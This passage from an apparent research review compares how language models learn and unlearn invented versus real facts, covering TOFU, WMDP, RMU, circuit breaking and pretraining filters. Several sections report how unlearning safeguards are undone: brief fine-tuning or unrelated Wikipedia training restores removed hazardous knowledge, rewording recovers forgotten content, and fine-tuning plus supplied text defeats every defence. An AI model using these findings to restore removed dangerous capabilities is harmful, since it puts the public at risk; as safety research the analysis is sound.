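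They created 693 such chains and fine-tuned four models on questions and answers about them, with 30 wordings of each pair. For 450 chains, the training data included the combined question and the two separate ones, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts, and the researchers tested them on the combined questions.

When the models could write out the intermediate step ("Russ's spouse is Hay"), they answered most of the combined questions correctly. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, although they stated the separate facts almost perfectly. For the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the correct city was no more probable than a city taken from another question.

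Performance improved when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when the researchers put them in the prompt along with ten other chains. Success with a shared document doesn't prove that the model combines the facts, because if "Showing" regularly follows "Russ" in training, the model can learn to connect the two directly. Documents made for synthetic document finetuning allow the same shortcut, since they present a fact together with its consequences. The tests of belief depth also let models write out their reasoning, which was enough for models to succeed in this experiment too.

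The failure may come from where fine-tuning stores the facts. A model processes each token through its layers in a fixed order, so it has to look up Russ's spouse, Hay, in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If fine-tuning stores the birthplace too early, the model passes that layer before identifying Hay. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training the two kinds of fact into separate groups of layers in the right order. The correct answers became slightly more probable but stayed close to chance. Training the model's internal values to represent the intermediate person didn't help either. The order of storage may still matter, but correcting it was not enough to fix the failure.

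In a 2025 revision, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues combined one invented fact with one that the model had learned in pretraining, as if Russ had married a real person. The model could now answer the combined questions more often than chance without writing out any steps. So a model can use an invented fact in silent reasoning, but it seems to need a real fact to connect it to. Perhaps pretraining stores a fact in more than one place because the fact appears in many contexts.

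Models don't always combine real facts either. Balesni and colleagues also tested nine leading models of 2024 on chains of real facts, counting only questions for which a model knew both parts. When the models didn't write out their steps, they failed completely in more than half of the question categories, so the difference between invented and real facts is one of degree. The successes are hard to interpret because the two facts may have appeared together in pretraining, a possibility that only the invented chains rule out.

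The result helps explain why the *Behemoth* model almost never changed Mary's town when an edit changed her employer. It also matters for unlearning. A model that has unlearned where Berit Halloway trained, but retains the fact that her teacher worked only in Antwerp, will probably fail to infer the city if it has to answer immediately, and an experimenter may conclude that the model can't recover the fact. The same model might infer the city if it wrote out its reasoning, or if the teacher were a real person who appeared in its pretraining data.

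### Which old facts support new ones?

Facts from pretraining differ in how well they support new learning. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) studied this by building invented facts on real ones. They started with a real relation, such as which continent a place is on, and assigned a random animal to each answer, for example a crab to Europe and a zebra to Asia. They then taught a model that the emblem of Paris in a certain novel is a crab, without mentioning continents, and asked for the emblem of Munich. The model had never been taught Munich's emblem, so it could answer correctly only by using what Paris and Munich have in common.

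Before fine-tuning, they measured how easily the continent could be read from the model's representation of a place. They trained a linear probe on some of the places and tested it on others:

readability = (the probe's accuracy on new places) − (accuracy of always guessing the most common continent)

Recalling a fact is different from representing it in a way that a simple probe can detect. A model may complete "Paris is located in" correctly even if no simple probe can find the continent in its representation of "Paris".

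Mehri and Schütze repeated the experiment with 70 relations and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, every model recalled all the emblems it had been taught. Within each model, the correlation between a relation's readability before fine-tuning and the model's accuracy on new subjects afterwards was between 0.87 and 0.92. It remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after they accounted for recall, the number of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text. When a fine-tuned model gave a subject the wrong emblem, such as the zebra (the emblem for Asia) for Munich, the answer that emblem stood for was more often among the probe's top answers for that subject than among the original model's own.

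The evidence is correlational, since nobody made a relation more readable while leaving everything else about it unchanged. But it suggests that a model's success with an invented fact depends heavily on the related real knowledge it already has. A model learning a new emblem for Paris can draw on everything it already associates with Paris, while for an invented person like Halloway it has little more than the associations of the name. Experiments on wholly invented people may therefore underestimate how far a new fact about a familiar subject spreads.

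### Which experiments depend on the difference?

Studies of how many exposures a model needs to reproduce a fact are largely unaffected by any difference in how models hold implanted and real facts. They compare the model with a control that never read the fact, and that comparison works even if the model can do little with the fact beyond reproducing it. Much the same is true of studies of verbatim memorization and storage capacity. Comparing unlearning methods on invented facts is also fair, as long as nobody assumes that the methods will rank the same way on pretrained knowledge.

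Studies of what follows from a fact are more vulnerable. If a model can't combine two invented facts without writing out its reasoning, the effects of an edit or a deletion will seem to spread less to related facts than they would with real knowledge. Researchers can reduce this problem by letting the model reason in writing and by connecting some invented facts to real people and places. They should not put the two facts in one document, because the model could then learn the conclusion directly.

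Narrow fine-tuning can leave a trace that shows up even when a model processes unrelated text, which makes it too easy to detect what the model has learned. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be unrealistic test cases for detection methods. The *Hubble* models probably have much weaker traces, because their inserted texts covered many subjects and were scattered through a large pretraining corpus, but nobody has reported checking.

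The closest substitute for a real fact so far is a plausible event described in thousands of varied documents. Slocum and colleagues found that acceptance of an implanted fact usually began between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. FictionalQA has 15 documents for each event. Models trained on such a dataset may well learn to repeat its facts, but there is little reason to expect them to use those facts as they use real ones.

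## Is invented knowledge easier to remove than real knowledge?

Most unlearning tests use invented facts that a model learned in fine-tuning, but most of what developers would want to remove from a chatbot is real information it learned in pretraining. Four studies have compared the two directly, and on the whole the invented facts were easier to remove. But the studies measured different things, and in each the invented and real facts differed in more than one way.

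### Direct comparisons

The most closely matched test uses models that take pictures as well as text. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced GEMMU, a benchmark with 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They also fine-tuned the models on 40 fictitious people and 40 fictitious landmarks as counterparts to the real ones, then applied the unlearning method NPO to both kinds with the same settings. In a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 8 billion, scores on the invented subjects collapsed within the first pass over the data to be forgotten, while scores on the real ones declined much more slowly.

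The size of this gap is uncertain. NPO ranked last of nine methods at removing real knowledge from both models, so it may exaggerate the difference. When Chew and colleagues averaged over eight methods, the gap was smaller, because some methods removed almost nothing and others badly damaged the model. Speed is also a weak measure of difficulty, since larger weight changes at each step would make a model forget either kind of knowledge faster.

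The forgetting curves come from questions about pictures, and a model can fail those without losing the fact. After unlearning with RMU, the Qwen model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictured real subjects fell from 88.8% to 2.5%. When the question named the subject instead, accuracy only fell from 86.3% to 83.9%. The model had lost the link between the picture and the name. It had learned the links for invented subjects recently, in fine-tuning, so those might break sooner regardless of what happened to the facts. At least one invented subject also overlaps with a real one, since the fictitious Opal Tower in Sydney shares its name with a real apartment building there.

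Real knowledge can be removed, but removing it can also damage knowledge the model is supposed to keep. Gradient difference reduced the LLaVA model's accuracy on pictured subjects it was supposed to forget from 74.9% to 4.3%, but it also reduced accuracy on subjects the model was supposed to remember from 72.3% to 48.5%.

*PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) compared how much removing invented and real people damages a model's general abilities. The researchers fine-tuned a LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters on 100 fictional people, then made it forget 50 of them. In a separate run, they made the original model forget 20 celebrities. Removing the fictional people lowered the model's score on MMBench, a general test of skills such as recognizing objects and reading charts, by at most about 10%. Removing the celebrities lowered it by over 90%.

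That is a huge difference, but the two runs may not have updated the weights in the same way. Kawakami and colleagues report using low-rank updates for the fictional people and don't mention them for the celebrities. If they adjusted all the weights in the second run, unlearning could have done far more damage. The choice of weights mattered in a further test with gradient ascent, where the MMBench score fell from 75.1 to 48.8 when they updated only the language part of the model, but only to 71.1 when they also updated the part that connects it to the image reader. Removing fictional people could also be destructive, and the model lost nearly all its general ability when they removed the 50 in five rounds of ten.

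Only one of these comparisons, which concerns text, found invented facts *more* entangled than real ones. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) removed 20 invented authors from the TOFU dataset and 20 celebrities from Llama-2-7B, one at a time, with 20 questions about each. They kept only celebrity questions the model could answer. With three of five methods, removing an invented author damaged the model's knowledge of the other invented authors more than its knowledge of real subjects. Removing a celebrity did about as much damage to knowledge of other celebrities as to knowledge of unrelated real facts.

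Ma and colleagues conclude that knowledge from fine-tuning is more fragile, but their retain set could also explain the result. In their main experiments it consisted of real quiz questions, so training on it would have protected real knowledge and left the other invented authors unprotected. The three methods that showed the pattern all use a retain set, and plain gradient ascent, which uses none, did not show it. NPO with a retain set didn't show it either, so the retain set can't be the whole explanation. The result also concerns damage to other invented authors, so it doesn't show that the target itself was easier to remove.

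Li and colleagues unlearned facts by editing in a refusal as the new answer, and found that the better method depends on the kind of fact. They removed 40 of 217 real facts and 20 of 400 invented facts about sales and employment contracts. The table shows how much the words in Llama-2-7B's answers overlap with those in the right answers, first for forgotten facts and then for retained ones.

| Method | Real facts, from pretraining | Invented facts, from fine-tuning |
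|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.82 overall | 1.00 overall |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.25 / 0.80 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.05 / 0.25 |
| WISE (editing) | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.94 |

Gradient ascent ruined the model on real facts but worked tolerably on the contracts. AlphaEdit did well on real facts but badly damaged the model's knowledge of the other contracts. Li and colleagues suggest that editing methods do better on pretrained knowledge because they were designed to alter it. Their general conclusion rests on counting which methods ranked in the top two for both forgetting and retention. This measure is crude, since it credits GRACE, an editing method that kept the retained real facts but hardly forgot the others. The contracts also resemble each other much more than the real facts do, which alone could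 explain why AlphaEdit damaged knowledge of contracts it was not meant to remove.

Some newer methods work on both real and invented knowledge. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports success with pretrained knowledge and with 20 TOFU authors. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) steers the model's activations on questions it should forget toward its activations on other questions, such as harmful requests or unanswerable questions. Harmful requests were the better target for fine-tuned facts, but the two targets worked equally well for pretrained facts. A developer who tuned this method only on invented facts would have missed that unanswerable questions are an equally good target for real ones.

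### A proposition about the cost of forgetting

Chew and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that pretrained knowledge is harder to remove. They give the model one score for the target knowledge and another for the knowledge it should keep. Forgetting succeeds when the target score falls to a chosen threshold, and γ is the drop required to get there. The cost is

cost = (score on kept knowledge in the original model) − (score on kept knowledge after unlearning)

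According to their proposition, a developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge at zero cost. For pretrained knowledge, under certain assumptions,

cost ≥ μγ² ÷ (2K²) − ε₀γ ÷ K > 0

The derivation treats unlearning as moving the model's weights some distance from where they started. K is the most that the target score can change per unit of distance, so the weights must move at least γ ÷ K. The constant ε₀ limits how fast a small move could improve the kept knowledge, and μ describes how sharply that knowledge declines as the weights move further away. A move of distance d therefore costs at least

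μd² ÷ 2 − ε₀d

Substituting d = γ ÷ K gives the formula. Suppose γ = 2, K = 4, μ = 8 and ε₀ = 1. Then the weights must move at least 0.5, and the cost is at least 8 × 0.25 ÷ 2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The bound on the cost is positive only if ε₀ is smaller than μγ ÷ (2K), which is 2 here.

The zero-loss half of the claim is true because the developer can reload the model saved before fine-tuning. This requires no unlearning method, and it counts as zero loss only because the proof uses that same earlier model as the baseline. Reloading also discards everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. To remove 20 TOFU authors this way, a developer would have to remove the other 180 too. By the same standard, pretrained facts could also be removed without loss, since the developer could return to a copy saved before the model was trained on them and use that copy as the baseline.

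The other half depends on three assumptions. The first two are fairly mild. The target score must not change too abruptly as the weights move, and the model must be close enough to its best on the kept knowledge that no small change would improve it much. The third is that moving the weights in *any* direction within the region harms the kept knowledge by an amount that grows with the square of the distance. This rules out a change that affects the target and leaves everything else alone, which is what unlearning and editing methods are designed to find. But a network with billions of weights probably has many directions in which the kept knowledge would hardly change.

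Chew and colleagues call the third assumption strong and their result conditional. The assumption comes close to presupposing the conclusion, since it amounts to saying that the target is entangled with everything else. The proof also doesn't refer to pretraining, so the same bound would apply to a fine-tuned model's invented facts if that model met the same three conditions and the damage from removal were measured against it. Experiments are needed to determine whether pretrained knowledge is in fact more entangled.

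### Fictional, or learned in fine-tuning?

In all four comparisons, the invented facts were learned in fine-tuning and the real facts in pretraining, so a difference in how easily they are removed could come from the content or from the stage of training. Researchers usually favour the second explanation. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes newly added knowledge as separate from pretraining knowledge and easier to control. Testing this explanation also requires invented facts learned in pretraining and real facts learned in fine-tuning, which none of the four comparisons include.

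*Hubble* provides the best example of invented facts from pretraining. Wei and colleagues had inserted both invented biographies and passages from little-read real books into the training data. From their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, they tried to remove half of the texts that had appeared 256 times while keeping the other half. The model was supposed to treat the removed texts as an otherwise identical model trained without the inserted texts did, and to stay the same in other respects. None of the three methods achieved this for the biographies or the books, and all of them damaged the model's memory of the texts it was supposed to keep. Using those texts as the retain set, instead of Wikipedia articles, didn't help, and two of the methods did worse.

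The biographies were not easy to remove selectively, even though they were fictional. They are hard to compare with the books because Wei and colleagues scored the books by probability and the biographies by multiple-choice accuracy. There was also no model fine-tuned on the same biographies. Adding one would take fairly little work, since the unperturbed twin has never seen them. Researchers could fine-tune the twin on the biographies, apply the same unlearning methods and test whether the stage of training at which a model learns them affects how easily they can be removed.

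*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) is the other study of invented facts learned in pretraining. It trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies and also removed real facts from OLMo, so it covers both kinds of content. But the small models were trained only on biographies and questions about them, which is very different from ordinary pretraining.

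Real facts taught through fine-tuning are hard to study because the model may already know them. MUSE, a benchmark for copyrighted text, fine-tunes models on material including the Harry Potter books and then makes them forget it. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an unlearning competition, used invented stories because a model may also have learned about Harry Potter from Wikipedia and social media. Chew and colleagues list one picture benchmark that teaches real facts through fine-tuning, OFFSIDE, which covers 80 real people. Some of what the model learns about them may be false because the benchmark concerns misinformation.

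*RESTOR* (2024) trains a model on false facts about real subjects, which fall between invented and real knowledge, then tests whether unlearning brings back the correct answers. The false facts displaced more of what the model knew when they were mixed with correct facts about unrelated subjects. The surrounding text can therefore change how firmly a model learns the same facts at the same training stage.

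| | Invented facts | Real facts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned in fine-tuning | Well covered: TOFU, and the invented subjects in all four comparisons | Thin: MUSE and OFFSIDE, with *RESTOR* as a mixed case |
| Learned in pretraining | Thin: biographies inserted by Wei and colleagues, small models trained by Krishnan and colleagues | Well covered: the real subjects in all four comparisons, facts removed from OLMo, WMDP |

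The best test of whether content affects how easily facts are removed would use real facts that were not in the model's training data, such as the dated drug approvals and rocket launches in *In-Cell Learning*. Researchers could fine-tune one model on these facts and another on invented facts in the same format, then try to remove the facts from each model. If both sets were equally easy to remove, the gap between invented and real knowledge would more likely come from the stage of training at which the facts were learned than from their content.

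Real and invented facts differ in two other ways in the existing comparisons. First, researchers pick real subjects that the model knows well. Kawakami and colleagues chose their celebrities from the 45, out of 153, that the model recognized reliably. Second, real facts that have survived pretraining are likely to be common ones. In 1-billion-parameter *Hubble* models, texts that stopped appearing partway through training could fade, whereas a fine-tuned fact is always among the last things a model learned.

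Invented knowledge also seems easier to remove partly because researchers have a complete list of the invented facts, which no one has for a real person. To test how much the list helps, Ma and colleagues had a fine-tuned Llama model write 20 questions and answers about each invented author, then used these as the forget set. With NPO, average forget quality, the p-value used in TOFU, fell from 0.53 with the original questions to 0.09 with the model's own. Longer lists of questions improved forgetting but generally did more damage to the rest of the model.

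### Frequency, wording and shared passages

Researchers can vary how a model learns a fact without changing the fact. In their experiment with invented people, Krishnan and colleagues gave one group ten times as many biographies as another. They trained four models with 20 million to 210 million parameters on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people. They then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about people in either the group with more biographies or the group with fewer.

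In the smallest model, gradient ascent pushed the score on questions about employers below 20% for both frequently and rarely mentioned people, so frequency made no difference by that measure. But when the model was given the start of a biography to complete, its score on employers was about 20 percentage points higher for the frequently mentioned people. Larger models also failed the questions but kept even more of this knowledge. A model trained to say "I don't know" still had the facts, since it scored 98% or above on completing biographies.

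The experiment on real facts used an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. It measured a fact's frequency by counting how often its two halves, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the model's pretraining text. The typical frequent fact appeared at least 100 times as often as the typical rare one. Frequent facts were again harder to remove. Even when the model stopped giving the right answer, its score on a true-or-false version of the question stayed at 99% or more.

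The effect of frequency therefore holds for real facts as well as invented ones, at least in direction. Real facts alone could not have established that frequency was the cause, because a famous capital is also connected to more of the model's other knowledge. Frequency probably also explains part of the gap in the four comparisons, since their celebrities were selected as people the model knows well.

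More wordings don't always make a fact harder to remove. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on TOFU and on 862 facts about 100 invented people, many of them related. The training data described each fact in either one wording or three. The models trained on three wordings did as well or better at unlearning in 44 of 48 comparisons. Half of those comparisons use a measure that favours models that already know more. On the measure that corrects for this, the same was true in about four in five comparisons.

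This seems to conflict with the result on frequency, because Krishnan and colleagues' extra biographies also used new wordings. But Krishnan and colleagues applied unlearning to questions and found the surviving knowledge in biographies, a format they had not used for unlearning, while Wu and colleagues kept the same general format throughout. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that varied wording helps unlearning spread to similar sentences, while many exposures leave more knowledge behind that a different kind of prompt can reveal.

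Packing facts together had a larger effect. In a third version of the data, Wu and colleagues wove all the facts about a person into a short passage. One passage describes Richard Perry, an airline pilot born in Maryland in 1956, along with his wife, children and parents. They tried to remove scattered facts, such as who Reid Perry's father is, and keep the rest of the passage.

They used two methods. One was gradient ascent. The other, called a task vector, trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and then moves the original the opposite way:

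new weights = original weights − α × (weights of the trained copy − original weights)

As unlearning gets stronger, a curve tracks how much of the knowledge meant to be kept survives against how much of the target knowledge survives. The area under this curve is 1 for perfect removal and 0.5 if both kinds of knowledge disappear at the same rate. The results below are for Llama-2-7B on the 100 invented people, with a forget set that stated each fact in several new wordings.

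| How the model learned the facts | Gradient ascent | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Three wordings per fact | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Woven into passages | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Woven into passages, but removing everything about a person | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Passages made of separate sentences | 0.60 | 0.69 |

With woven passages, gradient ascent was no better than damaging everything equally. Writing the same passages as separate sentences recovered most of the loss. Removing every fact about a person also helped, though less. In every row, the facts were invented, concerned the same people and were learned through fine-tuning. So neither being invented nor being learned through fine-tuning makes a fact easy to remove if it shares sentences with facts the model should keep.

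TOFU avoids this difficulty because its forget sets include every question about each author they cover. When Wu and colleagues merged each author's 20 questions and answers into a single long question and answer, the scores stayed between 0.58 and 0.60. In a real request, a public figure might want a chatbot to forget her family but keep her career, and a typical Wikipedia article covers both. Wu and colleagues expect their results to hold for pretraining, but they tested only fine-tuned models.

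## How do hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text differ from invented facts?

TOFU can list every fact that a model has to forget, because GPT-4 wrote those facts for the benchmark. Nobody has such a list for dangerous knowledge, or for everything a model has learned about a famous novel. Both reach a model through thousands of documents, most of which also cover other subjects, and a capable model can infer some of what is missing. The table gives a rough comparison, based on evidence that is uneven and weakest for inferability.

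| | Entanglement | Redundancy | Inferability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about an invented author | Low, mostly with the other invented authors | A few training sentences | Low if someone drew the value at random |
| Hazardous knowledge | High with neighbouring science and computing | High, across papers, textbooks and code | Probably high for a model that reasons well |
| Wording of a famous book | Low | High for passages that people quote | Low, except for predictable phrases |
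| Facts about a famous book | Moderate, with films, the author and fan culture | Very high | High, from summaries and reviews |
| Fact about a private person | Low | Often a single document | Low |

### What WMDP measures

The usual test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) published 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants worked out how a language model might help someone prepare an attack, then wrote questions that such a person might need to answer. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

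The questions leave out the most dangerous knowledge because a public list of it would help attackers. Instead, they cover research that comes before a hazardous technique, topics close to it, or single components of it. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive and checked the rest against US export rules.

A proxy of this kind works only if the published knowledge is closely tied to the unpublished knowledge. Li and colleagues reason that a model that loses the precursors will also lose much of what builds on them. They tested this with 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to release. Models scored about the same on these as on the published questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public quiz can stand in for a more sensitive one. But the withheld questions had the same origin and multiple-choice form,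 so the comparison doesn't show whether a model with a low score would be less useful to an attacker. Li and colleagues think it probably would be. They are more cautious about high scores, because a model may know the facts but be unable to put them together in the right order.

WMDP has the same guessing problem as FictionalQA. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biosecurity questions right. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

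### What removal costs in ordinary biology and computing

Li and colleagues also developed RMU, the unlearning method that appears in several of the comparisons above. It works on a model's internal values in one layer. On hazardous text, it pulls them toward a random direction u, stretched to a large size c. On ordinary text, it holds them where they were:

loss = average of ‖new values on hazardous text − c × u‖² + α × average of ‖new values on ordinary text − old values on ordinary text‖²

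The later layers can't process the stretched values properly, so the model can't use its stored knowledge. Li and colleagues applied RMU to biosecurity and cybersecurity, but not to chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit there would outweigh the damage. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after RMU for three open models. The last five rows come from MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects.

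| | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
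| All 57 subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The loss from removal is concentrated in the two subjects closest to the target and barely shows in the last row. Zephyr's virology score drops to the level of guessing, and the models lose between 20 and 38 points in computer security. They lose 1 to 5 points in college biology, which is a little further from the target.

Some of the loss in virology may be what the developers wanted. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their own test of harmless biology because it overlaps so much with WMDP. Someone has to decide whether a failed question in introductory virology counts as damage or success, a judgment that invented authors don't require because each one is either in the forget set or not.

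Li and colleagues protected the model's harmless knowledge by continuing to train it on Wikipedia articles. They had also collected harmless text from both fields, which was the obvious choice, but RMU worked better when the retained text was unrelated to the target. Closely related text can teach the model again what it is supposed to lose. TOFU avoids this problem because training on one invented author reveals hardly anything about another.

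Entangled knowledge explains only some of the damage. Thaker and colleagues took ordinary exam questions and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in the text used for unlearning. The right answer remained, and the original model generally did better with the new option. After RMU, accuracy fell by nearly 30% in college biology and by 28% across the exam. RMU trains a model to scramble its processing of hazardous text, and a single word can apparently trigger this in a harmless question, so the model may still have its knowledge of college biology.

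The damage also depends on the method and the model. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used WMDP's biosecurity papers with three unlearning methods. One is representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, which turns the model's internal values on hazardous text away from their original direction. Another is Erasure of Language Memory (ELM).

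| | WMDP biosecurity | College biology | College medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before | 67.5 | 72.9 | 57.8 |
| RMU | 30.9 | 60.4 | 44.3 |
| Rerouting | 28.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 |
| ELM | 32.3 | 46.3 | 41.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, before | 71.0 | 74.3 | 63.0 |
| RMU | 27.8 | 72.7 | 57.2 |
| Rerouting | 29.2 | 57.6 | 43.0 |
| ELM | 56.7 | 68.8 | 60.1 |

On Mistral, rerouting brought the hazardous score close to chance while lowering the college biology score by 3 points, whereas ELM lowered the biology score by 27. The rerouting result shows that the two kinds of knowledge can be at least partly separated. On Llama, though, rerouting lowered the biology score by 17 points and RMU by only 2, so a method's success on one model doesn't reliably predict its success on another. Results for computer security varied even more. On Mistral, removing the hazardous part lowered the computer security score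 by 2 points with RMU and 40 with rerouting. These figures also somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because Zhu and colleagues used the same WMDP questions to help choose the best settings for each method.

### Models that never received the knowledge

With invented facts, a retain model provides the standard for perfect forgetting. O'Brien and colleagues built the closest thing to one for hazardous biology by filtering out documents before pretraining. They used a Llama model to extract technical terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biosecurity forget set. Their strong filter then removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining text and 9.4% of the text for a shorter final stage. They trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on the remaining text and another on the unfiltered text, each on 550 billion tokens.

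| | No filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, choosing among the options | 42.97% | 35.37% |
| Biosecurity, each answer scored separately | 36.34% | 24.44% |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 56.05% | 55.53% |

In the second test, the model never sees the four options together. The researchers calculate the probability it assigns to each answer and count the most probable one as its choice. Guessing would give 25% on either test. The filtered model shows no detectable knowledge on the second test, but on the first it keeps more than half of its margin over guessing. Perhaps it worked out some answers from ordinary biology, which would be a case of inferability. More likely, it learned tricks for multiple-choice questions, because inference should also have raised its score at least slightly on the second test.

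The difference between a filtered model and an unlearned one appears when someone tries to teach the knowledge back. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to undo unlearning. Li and colleagues found that training on hacking-related text restored what RMU had removed. The filtered models, which truly lacked the knowledge, resisted 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of hazardous-proxy text, and further training on harmless Wikipedia text didn't affect their biosecurity scores. The same Wikipedia training quickly undid the protection on models that relied on circuit breaking. Much of what is called removal of real knowledge is therefore suppression. Tests on invented facts had suggested the same, since many models that passed TOFU relearned facts about its invented authors suspiciously fast.

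The filtered model is a less exact comparison than a retain model. The strong filter removes any document with two listed terms, so it also removes many harmless documents. When O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier to recheck flagged documents, it classified nearly half of those from the final training stage as safe to keep. The models were also weak by current standards, since the team trained the unfiltered one only until it got half of the original biosecurity questions right.

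A model that hasn't learned a fact can still use it if the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore regain much of the knowledge that filtering removed.

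O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the hazardous-proxy papers with false content and trained filtered models on the result, hoping that misinformation would protect the models better than ignorance. It didn't, and the models' scores on the real questions often rose. The false papers couldn't have taught them true biology, so the researchers suspect that the models learned what biology sounds like, which helped them pick plausible options. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw a similar effect with FictionalQA, where models improved on questions about events they had never read about. Claude also rewrote each paper separately, so the false papers lacked the consistent invented world that Slocum and colleagues used to implant beliefs.

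### Hazard as a skill

If Berit Halloway, the invented glassblower, wrote down every temperature and timing she uses, someone who memorized the list would still be unable to blow a vase. The same is true of much dangerous work, where learning the published facts is often easier than choosing a workable sequence of steps, noticing what went wrong and fixing it. WMDP includes some questions about laboratory troubleshooting, but a multiple-choice quiz can test only a little of these skills.

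The cybersecurity questions come closer to testing a skill, since about 880 of the 1,987 require the model to interpret program code or network data. A model answers such a question by reading code, which it learned to do from millions of harmless programs, so there is no fact to delete. A developer can't remove that ability and still sell a programming assistant. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. If so, it should work much less well for an ability that comes from nearly all of the data. They make a similar point about general tendencies such as toxic language, which filtering has not reliably prevented.

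Harmless facts can also be dangerous in combination. Each may appear in a standard textbook, and no filter would flag any of them alone. Balesni and colleagues found that models could rarely combine two separately learned invented facts in a single step, but usually could when they wrote out their reasoning. Current models routinely reason at length, so deleting a dangerous conclusion may achieve little if the model retains the facts that imply it.

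Invented facts in a dataset like TOFU have none of this structure. Every item has one answer and no item follows from the others, so a model that has lost them all has nothing left to forget. In a hazardous field, a model might lose every listed fact and still infer the dangerous part, or keep many of the facts and be no help to anyone. A method that does well on TOFU has passed a test of deleting separate facts, which is useful but only a small part of making a model safe.

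### The attempt to remove Harry Potter

Copyrighted books are less dangerous than hazardous knowledge but, if they are famous, at least as hard to remove. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a Llama chat model forget J. K. Rowling's novels. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books. If the copy favoured a word, such as a character's name, much more strongly than the original did, they treated that word as specific to the books. They then trained the original model to predict more generic words in those places.

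Eldan and Russinovich tested the result by asking the model 300 questions about Harry Potter and having GPT-4 score its answers from 0 to 5. The method worked well by this measure, though they warned that less conventional questions might reveal knowledge the test had missed. Thaker and colleagues describe two later audits that supported this warning. In one, the model answered multiple-choice questions about the books accurately, although its unlearning had been based on completing sentences. In the other, slightly rewording a request was enough to recover information. Some of the correct multiple-choice answers may have been guesses. For an invented author, researchers could use a retain model to measure how many, but it is hard to find a modern language model that was never trained on text about Harry Potter.

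Suppose a developer went further and deleted all seven novels from the training data before pretraining. The data would still contain reviews that name the characters, encyclopedia articles that retell the plots, fans' favourite quotations, journalism about the films, and other novelists' jokes about the school. The model would learn most of the story and a fair number of Rowling's sentences from these sources.

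Zhu and colleagues found a sign of this redundancy when they compared forget sets. One consisted of excerpts from the novels. For the other, GPT-4o-mini divided the subject into 10 areas and listed 20 topics in each area for each of four levels of reader, from elementary school to PhD. It then wrote five textbook chapters on each of the 800 topics, and the 20,000 longest sentences became the forget set. On a score that balances forgetting against damage to general abilities, the textbook consistently scored higher than the novels. It also scored higher than simpler textbooks written without the intermediate steps, so variety seems to matter.

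This is probably because a model's knowledge of Harry Potter takes many forms besides Rowling's prose, and a varied textbook covers more of them. But the test used multiple-choice questions about the story. The excerpts might have worked better if Zhu and colleagues had measured how much of the novels the model could recite.

### Protected wording and free facts

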